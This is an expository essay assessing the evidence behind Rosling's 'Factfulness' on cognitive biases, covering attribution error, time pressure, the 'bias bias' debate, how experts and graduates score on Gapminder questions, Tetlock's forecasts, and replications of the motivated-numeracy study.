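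In the classic experiment, published by Edward Jones and Victor Harris in 1967, American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what each writer really thought of him. Even students who were told that the writers had no choice about which side to take rated the writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 on a scale from 10 to 70, and the writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23.

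According to Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error*, a textbook chapter, people make this error more often when a stranger behaves badly. If they see a stranger screaming at a referee, they have seen him only in that one situation, and he may be a good neighbour.

Psychologists also long believed that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of this difference and found that it averaged no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. It shrank to zero when he corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished. For decades, psychologists had cited a handful of studies that supported the idea and overlooked a large number that found no difference or the opposite.

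Malle's result doesn't refute the correspondence bias, because people could overrate the role of character in their own behaviour as much as in other people's. His average also combines two opposite patterns that cancelled out. For bad events, people blamed circumstances for their own behaviour and character for other people's. For good events, they did the reverse. Blame is about bad events, so only the first pattern matters here, and it fits Rosling's claim.

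Still, people who look for someone to blame are more likely to explain an event badly than to get the facts wrong. Someone who blames only smugglers for refugees drowning can know exactly how many drowned. The mistake matters when governments choose a remedy, such as seizing more boats.

### Does hurry make people wrong?

No established bias matches the urgency instinct, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on time pressure. In 2005 Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes gave people ten seconds to judge whether conclusions followed logically. A puzzle of this kind is "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would make dogs flowers. People in a hurry relied more on whether a conclusion was believable and less on logic.

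Hurry can also make people believe false claims. Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook (2020) asked people to judge political headlines quickly while trying to remember a pattern, then let the same people think for as long as they liked. People believed more of the false headlines when they answered quickly, but extra time made no difference to their belief in the true ones.

However, a quick method isn't always worse. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson simulated choices under tight time limits. Rules that considered only the most important information often did better than a method that tried to weigh everything but ran out of time.

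Rosling was mainly worried about decisions. When he was a young doctor in Mozambique, people were being paralysed by a disease he feared might be contagious. The mayor of a nearby city suggested a roadblock, and Rosling agreed that something had to be done. Women who could no longer take the bus to market went by boat with their children, and they drowned when it capsized. The disease was konzo, which isn't contagious. Rosling had known he wasn't sure, but in his haste he acted without asking what people would do when the road was closed.

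The advice to take small steps can also be wrong. If the cases in an epidemic double every three weeks, waiting six weeks for better data means facing four times as many. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Gapminder itself produced material to convey how urgent it was.

None of this explains the low quiz scores, since people who rushed through the survey and clicked at random would have raised the average.

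### Are these habits inborn?

To show that a habit is an instinct, researchers would look for it in babies, in very different cultures and perhaps in other animals, and check whether it persists when people's experience changes. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling cite hardly any evidence of this kind. Their sources include Steven Pinker's book on language for the generalization instinct, a book on moral psychology by Jonathan Haidt for destiny and a management book by Peter Senge for blame. For size they cite an Ipsos survey, which shows that people misjudge shares but does not show that this tendency is innate.

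Of the ten instincts, fear is the one that *Factfulness* comes closest to showing is universal. It cites polls in the United States and Britain, where the three most common fears were the same: snakes, heights and public speaking. A fear of snakes could well be ancient, but two rich English-speaking countries are too similar to show that it is universal.

The book also borrows Kahneman's comparison of cognitive biases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem to differ in length because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Researchers disagree about whether even this illusion is inborn. In the 1960s researchers reported that it was much weaker in some societies, and that San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw it at all. In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued that it is largely inborn, partly because some animals see it, as do people born blind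 who have just gained their sight. Nobody has collected comparable evidence for most of Rosling's ten instincts.

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, objects to the comparison because it implies that people can't learn to avoid biases. In one study he cites, students worked out how likely it was that a patient with a positive test result really had a disease. After a two-hour course on replacing probabilities with counts of people, the share of correct answers rose from 10 to 90 per cent, and it was still 90 per cent three months later. This is less of a problem for Rosling than it sounds, because he thought people could learn to control their appetite for drama.

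The cross-cultural evidence is best for negativity. In 2019 Stuart Soroka and colleagues reported that people in 17 countries on average had stronger physical reactions to bad news than to good, although individuals varied widely. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's polling data, majorities in most of the 60 countries thought morals were declining. The evidence on blame suggests that it varies between cultures. In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared how an English-language and a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States reported the same murders. The English-language reporters wrote more about the killers' characters, and the Chinese-language reporters wrote more about their circumstances.

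An inborn tendency could still lead to different beliefs in different places. Most people like sugar, but obesity depends a lot on what food is available. In the same way, Chinese and German people could be equally drawn to bad news and still disagree about poverty because they have seen and read different things. The claim that such tendencies are instincts is therefore hard to test with a quiz, because it doesn't predict which facts people will get wrong.

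### Do researchers see biases that aren't there?

Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, thinks many supposed biases are random errors or sensible responses to limited information. He calls the tendency to see them as biases the "bias bias".

His simplest example is about coins. Most people think heads-heads-tails is likelier than three heads, and psychologists have treated this as a mistake because each has a one in eight chance in three tosses. But of the 16 equally likely sequences of four tosses, four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain three heads in a row, because a sequence of four heads contains that run twice. So people are right to think they are more likely to come across heads-heads-tails in a series longer than three tosses.

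This doesn't justify every participant's answer in the original experiments. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked about families with exactly six children. Of 92 participants, 75 thought the birth order boy-girl-boy-boy-boy-boy was less common than girl-boy-girl-boy-boy-girl. Here the run is as long as the whole sequence, a case where Gigerenzer accepts that the intuition is wrong.

Gigerenzer also reinterprets the finding that people overestimate rare causes of death. The pattern reverses when causes are grouped by people's estimates instead of by the true figures. In one study, causes that participants put at 10 to 100 deaths a year really killed about 50 to 500, so people seem to underestimate rare dangers. Both patterns appear whenever two sets of numbers are imperfectly correlated, just as very tall fathers tend to have shorter sons and very tall sons tend to have shorter fathers. He concludes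 that the errors were mostly random.

Random error can't explain the worst Gapminder scores, however. If people's errors about vaccination had been random, about half would have guessed too high and so chosen the correct option, which was the highest, but only 13 per cent did.

Gigerenzer's more damaging point is that the choice of questions can make people's judgement look worse than it is. Most people wrongly think that Rome is further south than New York, because it is warmer and warmer cities usually are further south. The rule is good, but anyone who used it would do badly on a quiz made up of exceptions. An analysis of 130 studies found that people were overconfident about their answers when researchers had picked the questions, but hardly at all when the questions were a representative sample. Gapminder picks its questions because people do badly on them, and Thaler, who didn't choose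 his that way, found only slight pessimism.

Gigerenzer also complains that psychologists use availability and similar labels to explain errors after the fact. Tversky and Kahneman had found that people wrongly think K is more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, supposedly because words starting with K come to mind more easily. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested all the consonants, neither how many words people could think of nor how quickly they thought of them predicted their answers.

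This complaint applies even more to Rosling's list, because with ten instincts to choose from, one will fit almost any wrong answer. If someone says poverty has doubled, the negativity instinct explains it, and if they say it hasn't changed, the destiny instinct does.

Gigerenzer accepts that people make errors, and he cites an analysis of 26 studies in which people's estimates of how often things occurred had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual frequencies. But those studies covered things such as words, pictures and letters, which people can count for themselves, unlike the world's vaccinations.

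He also stresses that there is little evidence that biases make people poorer, sicker or unhappier, though he concedes that this doesn't prove biases are harmless. In the Manchester Times article *Irrational decision or helpful evolutionary adaptation?*, a philosopher describes swimmers who wondered whether lakes were safe after an amoeba killed someone in Iowa in 2025. They may well have overestimated the danger, but by staying out of the water they would only have missed a swim.

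### Does psychology favour unflattering findings?

Lönnqvist (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that social psychologists have described human nature too negatively because journals, the media and textbooks reward dramatic findings. He also suggests, as an interpretation, that unflattering findings last because experts can offer to fix the faults they describe.

One of his examples is Solomon Asch's experiment on conformity, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Textbooks tend to cite the finding that about 75 per cent of participants went along with the group at least once, but about 68 per cent of all the answers were independent.

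Lönnqvist also counted pages in three introductory textbooks. They had 130, 130 and 154 pages on conformity, stereotyping, prejudice, discrimination and aggression, and 33, 38 and 44 on helping and cooperation. That is about four to one, but the chapters he counted make up less than a quarter of each book. Most such textbooks also have a chapter on attraction and close relationships, which his count leaves out. A medical textbook has more pages on disease than on health, but that doesn't imply that most people are ill. The count doesn't cover errors of judgement, so it has little bearing on the biases in the table above.

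Replications are a better test, and their results are mixed. In 2015 a large group of researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments and confirmed about half of those in cognitive psychology but only a quarter of those in social psychology. Biases of judgement have replicated better. The Many Labs project of 2014 repeated 13 experiments with 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all, and ten of the effects clearly replicated. Anchoring was stronger than in the original study. Lönnqvist accepts that many findings replicate, and he relies on one himself when he cites the Upworthy experiments as evidence that bad news sells.

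His criticism may fit *Factfulness* better than it fits research on judgement. Rosling was optimistic about the world, but he described people unflatteringly and offered a cure for their mistakes. The claim that people do worse than chimpanzees is also much more memorable than the finding that they did slightly better on life expectancy.

Replication doesn't answer Gigerenzer's criticism, because an effect can be real without being an error. Many Labs confirmed a famous result about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone, but they prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one in which 400 will certainly die. According to Gigerenzer, the difference disappears when researchers state both outcomes, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. Participants may have taken "200 will be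 saved" to mean at least 200, which is a reasonable reading of an incomplete sentence.

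## Do educated people and experts know these facts better?

Rosling first tested educated people in the 1990s, starting with his own students at the Karolinska Institute. According to Gapminder, he gave them five pairs of countries and asked which country in each pair had twice the child mortality of the other. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The students did worse than that, and professors who took the test did about as well as guessing.

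Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling explain that the students didn't know that many European countries had worse health than many Asian ones. In the pairs that Rosling later showed in a TED talk, for example, more children died in Poland than in South Korea, and more in Russia than in Malaysia. A student who assumed that Europe was healthier than Asia would get both wrong, although this is true for most pairs of countries. So Rosling's first test, like the quiz in *Factfulness*, consisted largely of cases where a reasonable assumption is wrong. Thirteen years later, he could no longer use the questions because the European countries had caught up.

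### How did professionals do on the questions?

*Factfulness* reports results from several audiences that Rosling lectured to, who voted with handheld devices.

| Who answered | Question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and Nobel laureates, Lindau, 2014 | Vaccination | 8% |
| Public, 14 countries, 2017 | Vaccination | 13% |
| Teachers, Norway, 2013 | Number of children in 2100 | 9% |
| Davos audience, 2015 | Number of children in 2100 | 26% |
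| Public, six rich countries | Number of children in 2100 | 15% |

The Lindau result is the most famous because the audience was at a meeting of Nobel laureates in physiology or medicine. In a passage reprinted in *almost every activist i have ever met* (2023), Rosling calls them the "intellectual elite of their field", but most were students and young researchers. The meeting had 600 places for young scientists, and only a few dozen laureates attended. Eight per cent of 600 is 48, so the people who answered correctly could have included every laureate in the room.

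Rosling asked that audience four questions. The science journalist Christine Gorman, who was there, writes in *The Future Belongs to Women Scientists and CEOs* (2014) that fewer than 10 per cent were right on vaccination and on the number of children, but that more people got the other two right. The passage on Lindau in *Factfulness* gives only the vaccination result.

The Norwegian figure comes from seven correct answers among 81 teachers at one conference. If those teachers had been a random sample, the true figure for all such teachers could plausibly be from 4 to 17 per cent. That range is far below the third who would be right by guessing, but it includes the public's 15 per cent, so teachers may not know less than the public. Dziuban quotes Rosling as saying he was shocked because many of them taught population trends. The United Nations had published the forecast only two months earlier,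 but its forecast from two years before was almost identical.

The audience at Rosling's session at the 2015 World Economic Forum in Davos did better than the public on the number of children, but still worse than random guessing. On extreme poverty, according to *Factfulness*, 61 per cent of them were right, a far larger share than among the public.

Lecture audiences aren't random samples, but these results show that a distinguished career doesn't guarantee knowledge of basic facts. They can't show whether education helps, because Rosling didn't ask similar people with less education the same questions under the same conditions.

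Gorman adds that one group, the chief executives of international companies, did beat the chimpanzees. *Factfulness* lists executives among the groups that got most answers wrong. Both can be true, since someone who gets 40 per cent right beats chance but is still wrong most of the time.

### Do graduates do better in the same survey?

Gapminder compared graduates with other people in a British survey in May 2013, and Rosling published the results in *Highlights from the first UK survey re ignorance of global trends* (2013). The 1,012 respondents were members of a web panel, and 373 of them said that they had a degree. Gapminder doesn't give results by education in its summary of the 2017 survey, and Our World in Data breaks down the Ipsos MORI survey by country only.

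Rosling gave figures for graduates and for the whole sample. The column for people without degrees is calculated from those and could be out by about a percentage point because of rounding.

| Question and correct answer | Graduates | People without degrees | Guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in 2100 (2 billion) | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Adults who can read and write (80%) | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| World life expectancy (70 years) | 20% | 36% | 20% |
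| Extreme poverty over 30 years (decreased) | 12% | 9% | 33% |
| Solar and wind power's share of energy (2%) | 37% | 26% | 20% |
| Life expectancy in Bangladesh (70 years) | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Babies per woman in Bangladesh (2.5) | 10% | 13% | 25% |

Graduates answered an average of 0.95 out of seven questions correctly, compared with 1.09 for people without degrees and an expected 1.68 for random guessing. The two groups differed by more than chance could plausibly explain on only three questions. Graduates did worse on the questions about literacy and world life expectancy, and better on the one about solar and wind power.

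On those three questions, graduates tended to choose lower numbers than other people. A low number is right only for the question about solar and wind power. So graduates may have known more about energy, or they may just have been more inclined to guess low.

The life expectancy answers suggest one way education could make people's answers worse. About 18 per cent of people without degrees chose 80 years, roughly the British figure, compared with 8 per cent of graduates. People who assume the world is like Britain will guess too high, but some of them will choose the right answer. Graduates were more likely to choose 60 years, which was decades out of date. They may have learned that the world is much poorer than Britain without learning how much it had changed. The survey can't confirm this, and Rosling's summary doesn't separate the effect of a degree from that of age, which matters because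 British graduates are younger on average than other adults.

### What have independent researchers found?

Researchers outside Gapminder have compared people by education on other subjects. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies, such as a carbon tax and building wind and solar plants on public land. In polls that described the policies in the same words, support for each was between 66 and 80 per cent, but the average estimates were between 37 and 43 per cent.

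People who had completed 12 years of school without getting a diploma gave estimates that were 28 percentage points too low on average, compared with 27 points for people with doctorates. Politics made a much bigger difference, with very liberal people 22 points too low and very conservative people 33. Hedging towards 50 per cent can't explain the error, because it would have left the estimates above 50 per cent.

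This is good evidence that education doesn't protect people from every shared misperception. But it is weak evidence about what education teaches, because a doctorate in chemistry doesn't cover what other Americans think of a carbon tax.

Essén, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2024) tested 731 Swedish doctors, midwives, nurses and hospital social workers on questions much closer to their work. Their paper, *Assessing knowledge of migrant sexual reproductive health and rights*, cites Rosling as the inspiration for the test, which had seven questions with three options each. The staff averaged 3.14 correct answers, compared with 2.33 for random guessing. Three-quarters knew that migrants from countries where female genital cutting is common become less accepting of it in Sweden. The group as a whole did little better than guessers when asked how much more likely migrant women from poor countries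 are than Swedish-born women to die of pregnancy-related causes.

When asked what share of women of reproductive age have access to modern contraceptives, only 13 per cent of respondents chose the right answer, 80 per cent. The question is ambiguous, though. According to United Nations figures for 2019, about 76 per cent of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy used a modern method, but only about 44 per cent of all women aged 15 to 49 did. A midwife who took "access" to mean use would have had good reason to choose 40 per cent.

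The results probably overstate how much these professionals know, because Essén and colleagues recruited people through email lists and dropped 310 who had left questions blank, many of whom gave up before reaching the knowledge questions at the end. Still, two comparisons within the sample suggest that training helps. Doctors scored higher than midwives, nurses and social workers, and people with fewer years of clinical work scored higher than those with more. Essén and colleagues attribute both differences to more thorough or more recent education. If they are right, the professionals learned the facts during their training and then didn't keep their knowledge up to date.

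In the Georgian survey, Alkhanishvili also asked whether antibiotics work against viral infections such as colds and flu. They don't, and 32 per cent of respondents knew it. The share was 35 per cent among people with only primary schooling and 30 per cent among those with higher education, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Age mattered more, as 47 per cent of people under 30 answered correctly, compared with about 30 per cent of older people. Alkhanishvili didn't compare people of the same age, so education could have a small benefit that these figures don't show.

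### When does education help?

Education does predict knowledge of many other facts. In 2019 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults 11 science questions, such as what causes the seasons. People with postgraduate degrees got about nine right on average, compared with about five for people who hadn't gone beyond high school. The political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996) that education was the strongest predictor of political knowledge.

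These results don't prove that schooling gives people the knowledge. Delli Carpini and Keeter also found that Americans knew about as much about politics around 1990 as they had in the 1940s, although far more of them had been to university. Educated people may know more partly because people who are already curious and read a lot are more likely to get degrees.

There are several differences between these surveys and Gapminder's, and three of them could explain the conflicting results.

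- *Whether schools teach the fact.* Almost every school teaches what causes the seasons, and few teach how many of the world's children get vaccines.
- *How recently the fact changed.* The cause of the seasons stays the same. In 1980 only about a fifth of the world's infants received the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and by 2016 the figure was 86 per cent. A teacher who learned the 1980 figure and never checked it again would choose the worst answer on Gapminder's test.
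- *How the researchers chose the questions.* Gapminder looks for facts that most people get wrong. If educated people did much better on a question, the average score would be higher and Gapminder would be less likely to pick it.

Rosling found little difference between educated people and others, but he chose his questions partly because nearly everybody fails them. Such questions leave hardly any room for education to show a benefit, though it could still show one if educated people did even as well as random guessing.

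Interest in a subject may matter more than education. Among the Australian investors who took the test for Firstlinks, 52 per cent knew that extreme poverty had almost halved, as did 61 per cent at Davos. Both groups follow the world economy, where the growth of China and India has been major news for decades. They did far worse on facts that investors rarely need. Among the Firstlinks readers, 16 per cent were right about girls' schooling and 20 per cent about the number of children in 2100. Firstlinks didn't ask its readers about their education, so the survey can't show whether interest matters more.

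### Can expertise make judgement worse?

Rosling attributes experts' mistakes to the single perspective instinct, the habit of relying on one favourite explanation or solution. He argues that experts are experts only in their own field, so a brilliant biochemist may know nothing about vaccination programmes. He also argues that people who have mastered one way of thinking apply it to problems it doesn't fit.

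One of his examples is the United States, which spends more on health care than other rich countries do, although people in many of those countries live longer. Someone who believes that markets solve every problem will struggle to explain this. Another example is democracy. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling cite the economist Paul Collier, who argues that elections in very poor countries can lead to violence instead of safety.

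Neither example involves getting a statistic wrong. A person can have one big theory about health care and still know exactly how long Americans live. So the low vaccination score at Lindau supports the point about the limits of expertise, but not the one about favourite theories. The best evidence for the second point comes from a study of forecasts.

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between the 1980s and 2003, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government's spending staying about the same, rising or falling. The experts gave each outcome a probability, and Tetlock later checked what happened.

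A common way to score such forecasts is to take the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), square it and add up the squares. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and gives each outcome a third always scores

(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67.

An expert who gives one outcome 90 per cent and the other two 5 per cent each scores 0.015 if the favourite occurs and 1.715 if it doesn't. To beat the person who knows nothing, this expert needs the favourite to occur at least 62 per cent of the time. A more cautious expert, who gives the favourite 50 per cent and the others 25 each, needs it to occur only 42 per cent of the time.

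On average, Tetlock's experts were barely more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts forecasting in their own field did no better than well-read experts from other fields. Having a doctorate, long experience or access to secret information made almost no difference.

Tetlock did find a difference between styles of thinking. He used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale from "hedgehog" to "fox", names he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained events with one grand theory and were sure of themselves, while foxes combined ideas from many sources and often changed their minds. Foxes forecast slightly better than the person who knows nothing. Hedgehogs didn't, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps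 because knowing more gave them more arguments for what they already believed.

This is the best support for Rosling's advice to use a toolbox instead of a hammer. But Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling go too far when they write that Tetlock's experts did worse than the public and worse than random. Tetlock's comparison group of students did worse than the experts, and only some of the experts did worse than chance. The book also wrongly treats forecasts and facts as the same kind of test. Anyone asked in 2018 how many children had received a vaccine could look it up, unlike someone asked in 1988 whether the Soviet Union would collapse.

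### Are psychologists better at judging how society changes?

Behavioural scientists were no better than other Americans at predicting how the pandemic would affect society. In spring 2020 Cendri Hutcherson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked 717 psychologists and other behavioural scientists, along with 394 other Americans, to predict its effects on matters such as depression, life satisfaction and violent crime in the United States. The scientists were no better than chance at predicting whether each would rise or fall. Those who considered themselves experts on a subject did no better on it.

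Six months later, the researchers asked another group of scientists and members of the public what had happened. The scientists still did no better than chance. This result is more relevant to the Gapminder questions than the forecasts are, because it shows experts getting the recent past wrong.

Peter Diep, a student of Grossmann's, looked for traits that make people better at such judgements. In *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times* (2025), he asked 644 Americans how 13 things had changed during the first six months or the first year of the pandemic. Most people got the direction right for five, including depression, religiosity and donations to charity. On the other eight, they either did no better than chance or mostly got the direction wrong.

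People who scored higher on a test of general knowledge were no more accurate. Accuracy was higher among people who spent longer on each answer, were more confident, or said they often thought about the limits of what they knew. Diep concludes that how people use information matters more than how much they know. That may be right, but his results are correlations, and someone who spends longer on an answer may simply care more about the subject. The first year of a pandemic is also unusually hard to judge because many long-running trends suddenly changed.

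Expertise in the subject being forecast helped in tournaments that Grossmann and colleagues reported in 2023. More than 100 teams of social scientists predicted monthly changes over a year in matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. But teams that had studied the subject they were forecasting were more accurate, as were those that used simple models and based their forecasts on past data.

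## Does reasoning ability protect against bias?

The poor record of experts doesn't show that good reasoners do no better, because someone can know a lot about a subject and still reason badly about it. Psychologists distinguish at least four things that people tend to lump together as cleverness. Schooling is someone's years of education or highest degree. Intelligence is how well they do on reasoning tests, though American researchers often use university entrance exam scores instead. Numeracy is skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check one's first answer before giving it.

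The best-known question about cognitive reflection comes from a short test that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. This is easy to check, but people who get the question wrong usually haven't done so.

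The four overlap in practice. For instance, the numeracy test in the best-known experiment on politics and reasoning includes all three questions from Frederick's test.

### Which biases does intelligence reduce?

In 2008 Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported seven studies in which many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. The biases in their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009), include anchoring, framing (the disease expected to kill 600 people), neglect of background proportions (the engineers and lawyers) and the sunk-cost effect, which makes people sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

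In a further experiment, ability did help people avoid some errors. One was belief bias, such as accepting the argument about roses because its conclusion is true. Another was denominator neglect, which leads people to prefer a bowl with 8 winning beans among 100 to a bowl with 1 among 10.

Experimental design explains part of the difference. Stanovich's group notes in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* that many classic biases are unrelated to intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. A person who reads only that 200 people will be saved has no reason to suspect that the wording matters. When people read both versions, they can see that both describe the same programme, and more intelligent people are more likely to notice this. Intelligence therefore seems to help most when the task contains some sign that people need to work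 out the answer.

The Gapminder questions contain no such warning. Nothing in the vaccination question suggests that the middle option is tempting but wrong, and people cannot calculate the figure of 88 per cent from it.

Most of these studies tested university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and that makes any correlation between ability and bias look weaker. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that overall scores on tests of rational thinking rise with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. So intelligence gives some protection against bias, but the amount varies a lot from one bias to another.

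Reasoning ability seems to give the least protection against myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's own beliefs or those of one's group. Stanovich and West measured this in a very large group of students by comparing people on opposite sides of an issue. Those who voted for George W. Bush, for example, were more likely than those who voted for John Kerry to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. They found such differences on 15 policy positions, and none of the differences was smaller among students with higher cognitive ability.

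This measure can't show whether students formed their beliefs about the invasion before or after choosing a candidate. A student who already thought that the invasion had made the country safer had a good reason to vote for Bush, so the gap between the two groups of voters may not be evidence of biased reasoning. The result does show that cleverer students on opposite sides were no closer than other students to agreeing about the facts.

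### Do clever people see their own biases?

In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to students and asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Students tended to rate themselves as less prone than others, a pattern called the bias blind spot. It was slightly larger among students who scored higher on tests of ability and reflection. Students with a small blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

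Jonah Lehrer's New Yorker article "Why smart people are stupid" popularised the study as evidence that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects this. West and his colleagues wrote that most biases are weaker among people with more ability, or unrelated to it. A clever student who claims to be less biased than average will therefore be right about some biases, but the claim was unjustified for the biases tested in this study, because ability made little difference to them.

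### Can numeracy make political bias worse?

Researchers have argued most about whether good reasoners use their skill to defend what their side believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults whom YouGov recruited in 2013. Each participant interpreted the results of an invented experiment, which in one version tested a new cream for skin rashes.

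| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the last column. Most people look at the biggest number, 223, and compare it with a neighbour. It is larger than the 75 users who got worse, and larger than the 107 people who got better without the cream. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works. But more people used the cream than didn't, so the counts have to become shares:

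223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75 per cent, and 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84 per cent.

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse. In a second version, Kahan and colleagues swapped the two column headings, which reversed the right answer, but the raw counts were still misleading. Two more versions used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with "crime decreased" and "crime increased" as the headings.

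Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. As on the Gapminder test, a plausible shortcut led people to do worse than chance. Numeracy helped on the skin-cream problem, which 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth got right, but only 57 per cent of that group got the gun problem right.

The difference came from politics. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban cut crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that the ban raised crime. In the study's statistical model, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, and people with high numeracy were 45 points more likely. On the skin-cream problem, party made no meaningful difference at any level of numeracy.

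Kahan and colleagues argue that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. Suppose the table shows that crime increased in 223 of the cities with a ban. A conservative takes this as proof that the ban failed and stops there. A liberal dislikes the answer and looks again, but only a numerate liberal will then work out the percentages that reverse the conclusion. Numeracy therefore improves people's answers mainly when their first reading gives an answer they dislike. The researchers call the motive identity-protective cognition. They argue that one person's opinion about gun control has no effect on the crime rate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends.

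The evidence for the central claim was never very strong. The gap grew by 20 points between low and high numeracy, with a margin of error of 16, so the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Another result fits the theory less well. People of average politics and numeracy were about 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban cut crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't expected this, and they suggest that many people of all political views thought a ban wouldn't work. If so, prior beliefs about guns affected how people read the table, separately from party loyalty.

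### Has anyone repeated the result?

Many researchers have tried to replicate the finding that numeracy makes people more biased when they read political data, mostly without success. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people read political data in a biased way, but that numerate people were no more biased than others. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed that this was a convincing replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 Western Europeans a question about immigration and also found bias that didn't increase with numeracy.

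Emil Persson and colleagues then ran a much larger test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), with 3,000 people. They preregistered it, committing to a method and an analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most interesting result. They found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

Kahan and Peters had replied to earlier failed replications by arguing that small samples of volunteers don't represent ordinary Americans. To meet that objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a panel of 2,355 Americans recruited by random sampling, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with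 the same numbers as in the original experiment.

Participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and this gap was the same size at every level of numeracy. More numerate participants did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the only topic in the original experiment, the gap was smaller among the more numerate half (about 2 points) than among the less numerate half (about 19 points). These two figures are rough, because each topic had roughly 470 participants, but they don't support the original finding.

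Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts to reproduce the effect. One independent team, in Australia, had succeeded, six teams had failed, and three, including Persson's, had found mixed results.

A more recent study appears to support part of the idea. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave the original problems to 1,000 Americans. Numeracy didn't increase the effect of party, but it did seem to increase the effect of people's earlier opinions on the subject, even for skin cream. I would give this little weight, because some of the answers look odd. On the skin-cream problem, 37 per cent were right when the data agreed with their earlier opinion and 61 per cent when the data contradicted it, the opposite of what a bias towards one's own side would produce. More numerate people also did worse on two of the four versions.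 This could have happened because paid online participants rushed through the survey.

Later studies have supported the bias more consistently than the claim about numeracy, though its size depends on how hard the problem is. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that asked people to judge from a table of figures how Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism. Participants again read the table more accurately when the answer suited their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table reduced it a lot. People seem to rely on their existing beliefs when the answer takes effort to work out, and to accept an unwelcome answer more readily when they can see it.

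### Why do educated opponents disagree more?

The experiments with tables leave open what happens to opinions outside the laboratory, where educated people on opposite sides often disagree more than other people do. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (2017), Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff studied this in a large survey of the American public. They measured education in three ways, by people's highest degree, the science courses they had taken and their score on a test of general science facts.

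On stem cell research, the big bang, human evolution and climate change, people with more education or science knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines than people with less. Researchers found little such division on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Genetically modified food is controversial too, so controversy alone does not produce this division. A party or a religion must also have taken a side on the subject.

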